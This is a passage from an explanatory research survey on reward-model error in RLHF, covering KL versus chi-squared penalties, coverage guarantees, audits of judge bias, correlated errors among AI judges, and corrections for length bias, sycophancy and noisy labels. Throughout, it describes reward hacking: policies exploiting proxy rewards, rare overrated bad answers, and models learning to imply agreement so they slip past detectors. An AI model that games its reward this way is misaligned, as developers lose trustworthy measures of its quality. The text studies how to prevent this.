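| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Same as on actions |

(The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one based on situations alone and one on situations and actions.)

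All five proxies were positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, yet without a penalty every trained policy did far worse than the reference. Occupancy penalties beat action penalties in all of the first four environments, where this choice usually mattered more than the choice of divergence. Among action penalties, chi-squared did slightly worse than KL in three of the five environments.

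In RLHF, the median chi-squared run beat the median KL run by 0.13 points. This is weak evidence, because the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. Chi-squared has a clearer advantage in stability. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the five chi-squared runs beat the reference policy between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a similar median, 51.5%, but one of them won only 12% of the time.

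Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It improved on the reference at five of the nine penalty weights tested, which spanned a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two. This could matter more in practice than the 0.13 points, because developers can't choose the weight by looking at the true reward.

However, the larger reward model is an imperfect standard. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report a policy trained directly on it because they found that strong enough optimization could exploit it too. Any bias that both reward models share counts as quality, as in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

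### When the error comes from limited data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) arrives at chi-squared divergence from a different assumption, that judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with true utility as the score. The reward model's error then comes only from having too few comparisons, especially of outputs the reference policy rarely produces.

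Cauchy–Schwarz shows why chi-squared divergence suits this kind of error:

|average error under π| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error under π₀).

More comparisons reduce the second factor. The first factor is the square root of what Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the reference policy's data cover the outputs that π favors.

Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of direct preference optimization. The change adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If we weight the two penalties β/2 and β, the optimum satisfies

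R = β · [log(π/π₀) + π/π₀] + constant.

With KL alone, training multiplies the odds of one answer relative to another by 100 if its reward is 4.6β higher. With the combined penalty, raising one answer's probability 100-fold while the other's stays the same requires its reward to be 103.6β higher.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons their pessimistic method needs to match any given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. For methods without pessimism, the number depends on the worst coverage among all the policies that training could choose. Since the reference policy covers itself perfectly, their guarantee also implies that the trained policy is never much worse than the reference.

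This guarantee does not cover the judges' own biases. If judges prefer longer responses, for example, more data doesn't remove that preference, so the algorithm competes with the best well-covered policy as measured by the judges' biased standard. Theorem 5.1 makes no assumption about the source of the error, so it covers biased judges too, but it requires a value for ρ.

Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences don't follow a single score, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the policy it is meant to match.

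### Low training error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. A low average error implies a high correlation if it is low relative to the variation in quality. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of V, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. A small error can still fail to meet this condition. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, where one output in a thousand was bad, the mean squared error was 0.004, but the variance of V was 0.001. That makes ε about 4, so the result guarantees nothing, and the correlation was −1.

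Lukas Fluri and five co-authors studied this problem in a 2025 conference paper. They measure harm by regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls below the best possible, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with low error on it leads to a policy with low regret.

Their Theorem 6.1 applies this to RLHF with a KL penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, the reference policy's outputs are not a safe distribution, meaning that some reward model predicts choices almost perfectly on those outputs but still leads to high regret.

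This takes very little error. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer once in a million tries, and β is 0.1. If the reward model scores that answer 1.84 points above all the others, the tilted policy gives it 99% of the time. If the answer's true quality is 3 points below the others, the mistake adds only about 0.000005 to the average size of the error under the reference policy. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the reward model would have to score the bad answer about 200,000 points above the others for the policy to give it 99% of the time.

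Fluri and colleagues expect their condition to hold for language models, which give most possible answers a very small probability. They describe a chatbot whose reward model penalizes harmful answers written in ordinary text but has almost never seen one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could overrate such answers without a noticeable increase in training error.

Any distribution that gives every output some probability is safe if the allowed error is small enough. Without a penalty, however, the derived error limit is proportional to the probability of the rarest output, which makes it impractically small for a language model.

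### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. Under their definition, a distribution is unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

The 2026 experiments support this objection. Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize their own bound in the same five environments, using assumed correlations between 0.3 and 0.9. Every policy achieved a higher true reward than the reference, but none was guaranteed to do so. In the traffic simulator, the worst case was 268 standard deviations below the reference. In RLHF it was 0.10 below, compared with 1.84 below for the policy trained with the earlier chi-squared method. However, the more cautious policy raised the true reward in RLHF by 0.35 points instead of 0.54.

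However, training searches for high rewards rather than sampling reward model errors at random. The unpenalized policies in all five environments show that positively correlated proxies can fail badly under such a search. A worst-case bound is also appropriate for a developer who knows only ρ, because they can't rule out the worst case.

The bounds are therefore too loose to predict what a particular reward model will do, or to be the only basis for choosing β. A stronger guarantee requires knowing more about how the error relates to quality. For the tilted policy, knowing that the calibration curve never falls would be enough.

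Liu and colleagues assumed instead that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In policies trained on this assumption, the guaranteed change became positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in the traffic simulator and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. But when they allowed the true reward to depend on features missing from the proxy, such as commute time or political cost, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. An assumption about the error can extend the guarantee only if it is correct. Even the value of ρ has to come from outside the reward model, usually from a sample of outputs with trusted labels.

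## Measuring and correcting correlated error

A single correlation ρ is not enough to identify which outputs the reward model overrates. Developers who have trusted labels for some of the reference policy's outputs can also measure the average true quality at each reward model score and how the error varies with the length and tone of the output.

### An audit of the reference policy

To measure correlated error, a researcher can sample eight outputs from the reference policy for each of 500 prompts, score all 4,000 with the reward model, and have people who can check the answers label their quality. Anything shared by all answers to a prompt cancels in training, so the researcher then subtracts each prompt's average label from its labels and its average score from its scores.

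Two outputs per prompt would be too few. After the subtraction, their errors are opposites, such as +0.4 and −0.4, so the error looks equally variable on good and bad outputs even if it isn't. With eight outputs, if the error variance is 1 on four and 0 on the other four, we would measure variances of 0.81 and 0.06.

The slope of the error on quality, δ, needs some care, because noise in the labels makes it look more negative than it is. Two independent labels per output, A and B, solve this problem:

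δ = Cov(A, R − B) / Cov(A, B).

The noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, so it drops out of both covariances. This formula gives a slope of zero for the classical judge whose slope falsely appeared to be −0.2. The size of δ means little if scores and labels have different units, since doubling every score doubles 1 + δ. But if better outputs score higher on average, δ is above −1 in any units.

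Grouping outputs by label and computing the variance of the scores in each group shows how the error's spread changes with quality. A wider spread among poor outputs is a warning sign, because strong optimization will favor the overrated ones.

Developers can estimate the calibration curve by grouping outputs by score and averaging the labels in each group. Labeling extra high-scoring outputs doesn't bias this curve, because it conditions on the score. The other estimates would need weights to correct for the oversampling.

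Finally, one can regress the label on the score, length, squared length and a measure of tone. A negative coefficient on length means that among answers with the same score, longer ones are worse. A positive coefficient is harder to interpret, because the reward may undervalue length, or the score may be noisy and length may carry extra information about quality.

This regression can detect problems that the calibration curve does not show. In the earlier example where extra length helps only up to a point, the curve turns downward only at scores that one reference answer in 90,000 reaches. But with 1,000 labels that have a noise of half a point, the regression would give a coefficient of about −0.25 on squared length, with a standard error of about 0.01. Using this result to predict the later decline assumes that the same quadratic holds for answers much longer than any in the sample.

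### How far the audit reaches

The labeled outputs can also predict the quality of a tilted policy before anyone trains it. Weight each output by w = exp(tR) and take the weighted average of the labels. As t grows, a few high-scoring outputs receive most of the weight. The usual measure of how many outputs still count is

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

In a large sample, the effective sample size divided by the number of outputs is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If rewards are normal, this fraction is exp(−2 · KL).

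| KL from reference (nats) | Effective share | Effective labels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 1 | 14% | 1,353 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.5 |

Best-of-n is easier to predict because its weights are less extreme. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.17 nats and an effective share of 3.1%, compared with 0.18% for a tilted policy at the same KL.

Scoring an output takes less work than labeling it, so developers could score many more outputs and label mainly those with large importance weights. But at a KL divergence of 5 nats, they would have to score about 2.2 million outputs to get an effective sample of 100, and the result would apply only to the ideal tilted policy.

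### Reusing old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to keep the reward model accurate during training without collecting new outputs or labels. They pause training, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, and then continue. Each comparison between answers y₁ and y₂ gets the weight

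[π(y₁) · π(y₂)] / [π₀(y₁) · π₀(y₂)],

so pairs that the current policy π is likely to produce count for more. With unlimited comparisons, the result is the best reward model of its kind for the current policy's outputs. A reward model flexible enough to fit the judges' choices everywhere would not need the weights.

Each comparison involves two outputs, so the effective share falls to exp(−4 · KL) for normally distributed rewards, or 0.03% at 2 nats. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments. This reduces a weight ratio of a million to 1.014, so the comparisons count almost equally.

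The method still gave better policies. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy against reference summaries. The policy's win rate, averaged over three runs, was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of the method.

However, the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy at each round. In a separate single-run test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain therefore came from moving the reference point. Lowering β alone helped PPO but did not match the full method.

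Reweighting also can't correct the judges' own biases, any more than extra comparisons can.

### Fresh labels and old corrections

Labeling outputs from the policy as it trains is more reliable. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, 400 labels give its average to within about 0.1 point, at 95% confidence. Developers can repeat this at intervals and stop training when average quality stops rising, even if the reward is still going up.

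To collect fewer labels, evaluators might reuse an old labeled sample to correct the judge's scores on new outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several such corrections for yes-or-no judgments. Each relies on a different property of the judge staying the same between the old outputs and the new ones.

The earlier checker fails 10% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. Suppose we also have a large labeled sample of reference answers, of which one in ten is right. The table applies four estimates to two new sets of answers. One set comes from a better model on which the checker has the same error rates. The other comes from a policy trained against the checker until every answer passes.

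| Estimate of the share of right answers | What must carry over | Better model (truth: 70%) | Policy trained on the checker (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that passes | Nothing, but errors must cancel | 66% | 100% |
| Share that passes, plus the old average of V − R | Average error | 58% | 92% |
| Old accuracy of each verdict, applied to the new verdicts | Chance that an answer is right, given the verdict | 33% | 50% |
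| (share that passes − f) / (1 − f − m) | Chance of each verdict, given whether the answer is right | 70% | 112.5% |

Lee and colleagues recommend the last formula because the judge's error rates can stay the same when the share of right answers changes. This assumption is reasonable for a new model that was not trained against the judge. It fails for a tilted policy, because tilting favors wrong answers that the judge passes and so raises the judge's error rate on wrong answers. However, tilting preserves the average quality at each score, so the third estimate is correct.

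Real training can also change that by changing which answers share a score, so old labels can't fully replace new labels on the trained policy's answers.

Even when the human labels must be newly collected, a judge can reduce the number needed by scoring unlabeled outputs, but often not by much. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, Lee and colleagues found that their formula brought the bias of GPT-4.1-mini's win rates close to zero. But the formula was not more precise than averaging the same number of human labels for any of the seven judges they tested. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85% of the time to beat human labels alone, even in the most favorable case, when half the answers are right. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

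*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges of occupational tasks, with workers' labels as the standard. Combining the judges' scores with the labels typically gave estimates no more precise than those from labels alone. A linear correction can reduce an estimate's variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between score and label. That squared correlation was at most 0.085 here, so the correction could lower the standard error by at most 4.3%.

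### Why a second judge does not settle the matter

Developers may instead ask a second AI judge to score the same outputs and treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose both judges' scores have the form

R = V + (shared length premium) + (own noise),

where V has variance 1 and the premium and each judge's noise have variance 0.5, all independent. The correlation between the two judges' scores is 1.5/2 = 0.75. If their errors were independent, this would equal the reliability ratio. The true ratio is 1/2 = 0.5, because the shared premium raises their agreement without making either score more accurate.

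Averaging more judges reduces their individual noise but not the premium they share. With nine such judges, the average score has a reliability ratio of 0.64, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.67. Yet the average scores of two separate panels of nine would have a correlation of 0.96.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error real judges share. Nine models from seven developers labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The standard was the majority label from 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

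k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli found φ = 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these cases may be ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree. But on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the correct choice is fixed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

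Choosing judges from different developers reduced error correlation only a little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

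### Two scores as instruments

Economists also use repeated measurements to correct regressions. In *Estimates of the Economic Return to Schooling*, Ashenfelter and Krueger collected multiple reports of each twin's education and found that reporting errors made the payoff to schooling look too small. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that each extra year of schooling raised wages by 12% to 16%.

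The method uses one measurement as an instrument for the other. Suppose we want the slope b of some outcome W, such as whether users return, on quality V. With scores R₁ and R₂ from two judges, the instrumental-variable estimate is

Cov(W, R₂) / Cov(R₁, R₂).

This equals b if both errors are classical and unrelated to each other. Snell (2025), in *OLS Estimation when Two Noisy Measures of a Regressor are Available*, stresses that both conditions are necessary and proposes tests for them.

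The two judges that share the length premium violate the second condition. If the premium is unrelated to W, an ordinary regression on one judge's scores gives 0.50b, and using the other judge as an instrument gives 0.67b. The instrument corrects for the judges' individual noise but not for their shared error.

Mean-reverting error violates the first condition and makes the instrumental estimate too large. If both judges have δ = −0.2 and independent noise of variance 0.25, the ordinary estimate is 0.90b and the instrumental estimate is 1.25b. The true slope lies between them, so economists can use the two estimates as bounds. The bounds hold if the errors are negatively related to the truth and otherwise independent of each other, and if the reliability ratio is at most 1.

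With the shared premium, both estimates are below b, so the true slope lies outside the bounds. *Identification with Imperfect Instruments* allows an instrument to share some of the error. It assumes that the instrument and the explanatory variable are correlated with the regression's error term in the same direction, and that the instrument's correlation is weaker. In our example, the assumption about direction implies only that b is at least as large as the larger estimate.

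Length may also affect W directly, for instance if users come back because they like long answers. The score is then related to W even when we hold quality constant. Chalak and Kim (2017) show that the data don't determine the slopes in this case, and they derive bounds under additional restrictions. Estimating the slope requires evidence from outside the scores, such as trusted labels or an experiment.

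### Recalibrating the score

We can also use labels to correct the reward, most simply by training on the calibration curve κ(R) instead of R. Isotonic calibration estimates this curve under the constraint that it never decreases, which helps when labels are scarce.

Isotonic calibration flattens the true curve wherever it falls. In the first section's example, the worst of the three answers has the highest score, so the isotonic fit combines the two highest-scoring answers and gives both a score of 1.9. Training then no longer favors the confident wrong answer over the full correct one, so strong optimization raises average V to 1.9 instead of lowering it to 0.

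More generally, isotonic calibration that is exact on each prompt produces a calibrated reward, so average quality under the tilted policy can't fall.

A score can be well calibrated on average and still be uninformative. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, isotonic calibration reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 for every near-complete judge configuration, but estimating the share of acceptable answers from the recalibrated scores gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating directly to the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 points or less, but predicting the same constant for every answer did about as well without using the judge.

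### Removing what length predicts

Another correction is to regress the reward on length and subtract the part that length predicts. This needs no labels, but it assumes that length neither makes a response better nor correlates with anything that does.

Let L be length in standard deviations and q the part of quality unrelated to it, both standard normal and independent. Suppose that

V = q + 0.5L and R = q + L,

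so the reward values length twice as much as it should. Subtracting everything that length predicts leaves q. The original reward has a correlation of 0.95 with quality, while q has a correlation of only 0.89. At any fixed KL, the correction therefore reduces the gain in V by about 6%. It would help only if the reward overvalued length more severely, by a factor of more than 2.7.

The result changes if extra length eventually does harm, as in V = q + 0.5L − 0.25L². Training on q then doesn't change length, so quality never declines. At 9 nats, it raises average V by 4.2 points, compared with 2.25 for the original reward. The original reward is better only below about 0.12 nats.

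Developers with trusted labels can avoid this tradeoff by predicting quality from score and length together. In the linear example, regressing V on R and L gives R − 0.5L, which equals true quality. Noise in the labels makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, unless the labelers also overvalue length. The correction can still fail on answers much longer than those in the sample, or if training exploits another feature. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, the policy became more confident and less accurate.

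A single length correction may not suit every prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best level of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. The regression should therefore let the effect of length vary with task type.

### Edited answers and causal reward models

Developers can measure the length premium without quality labels. They lengthen an answer, keep its content the same, and compare the rewards for the two versions. If the edit leaves quality unchanged, the difference in reward is the premium for the added length. They can do the same for tone by adding or removing expressions of confidence.

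Edits also supply combinations of features that are rare in ordinary data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out two conditions a reward model needs to predict choices between new texts. A set of underlying features must capture everything that affects people's choices, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. If accurate answers in the data were always long, no analysis of those data could separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. Adding short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones would make it possible to separate them.

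But changing only one feature is difficult. A longer answer may add useful detail or become harder to read, and a more confident one makes a stronger claim. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the edits to see whether they changed quality.

Causal reward models build this idea into training. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes them as models whose reward must stay the same when only irrelevant features change. Someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. If they choose length when longer answers are in fact more useful, the reward loses that information, as it does when we subtract everything that length predicts.

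Fokoué also proposes randomly assigned response templates as an instrument for quality. This requires that the templates affect people's preferences only through quality, but a template works by changing the format, which is a surface feature. Random templates would be more useful for measuring how much judges reward format. The paper is theoretical and does not test either proposal.

### A penalty for agreement

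Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for agreement with false beliefs. On prompts where the user is wrong, it subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees:

λ = max{0, (1/t) · log(E₀[exp(tR) given agreement] / E₀[exp(tR) given correction])}.

This is the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was under the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected policy among all policies that meet this condition.

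The penalty does not remove all of the bias. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user's false belief and the other half correct it, correcting it adds 1 point of true quality, and β is 0.5. Training on true quality would then make 88% of answers correct.

| Bonus for agreement | Penalty λ | Correct without penalty | Correct with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
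| 1.6 | 0.6 | 23% | 50% |

With a bonus of 0.6, training still makes agreement less common, so the penalty is zero and the judges' bias remains. With a bonus of 1.6, the penalty only returns agreement to the reference policy's rate. To reach 88%, developers would have to know the size of the bonus and subtract all of it.

The penalty also has to change with optimization pressure. In the earlier example, where most agreeing answers were plausible and a few were absurd, agreeing answers averaged 0.09 points less reward than corrections. But the penalty has to be 0.30 at t = 1, because training can drop the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones.

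Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Both versions require a way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them. They warn that detectors are noisy and that training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes, for example by implying agreement without stating it.

They did not test the correction themselves, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show how much other useful behavior the smallest penalty would preserve.

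### A few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a much larger set of unreliable ones. The method applies to yes-or-no labels on single answers. Both the chance of marking a right answer wrong, m, and the chance of marking a wrong answer right, f, can vary from answer to answer.

If we knew these rates, we could replace each observed label, 0 or 1, with

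(label − f) / (1 − f − m).

For f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they should. CleanRM applies the same correction to the training loss. If the rates are correct, the corrected loss on average equals the loss on clean labels.

Estimating the rates is harder, because each answer usually has only one label. CleanRM trains a small network to predict the rates so that the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on answers with similar content.

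Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets by keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping some of the rest. The table shows the share of variance in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always predicting their average would.

| Dataset | No correction | Best competing method | CleanRM |
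|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Letting the error rates vary was important. With one rate for every answer, the figure for HelpSteer was only 0.10.

The more accurate reward models also led to safer policies. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models, its safety score on HarmBench was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM. CleanRM also scored highest on the other two safety benchmarks and with a second policy model.

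However, the noise in these experiments was artificial. Pan and colleagues flipped labels at rates based on another reward model's predictions, and the resulting errors may not resemble those caused by real judges' preferences for length or agreement. Their main comparison also leaves out a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy labels added.

CleanRM's most important limitation is that it assumes the trusted labels are correct. If the experts who provide them also prefer confident answers, CleanRM will keep that preference in the reward. Developers can test for this by giving the experts pairs of answers that differ only in how confident they sound.
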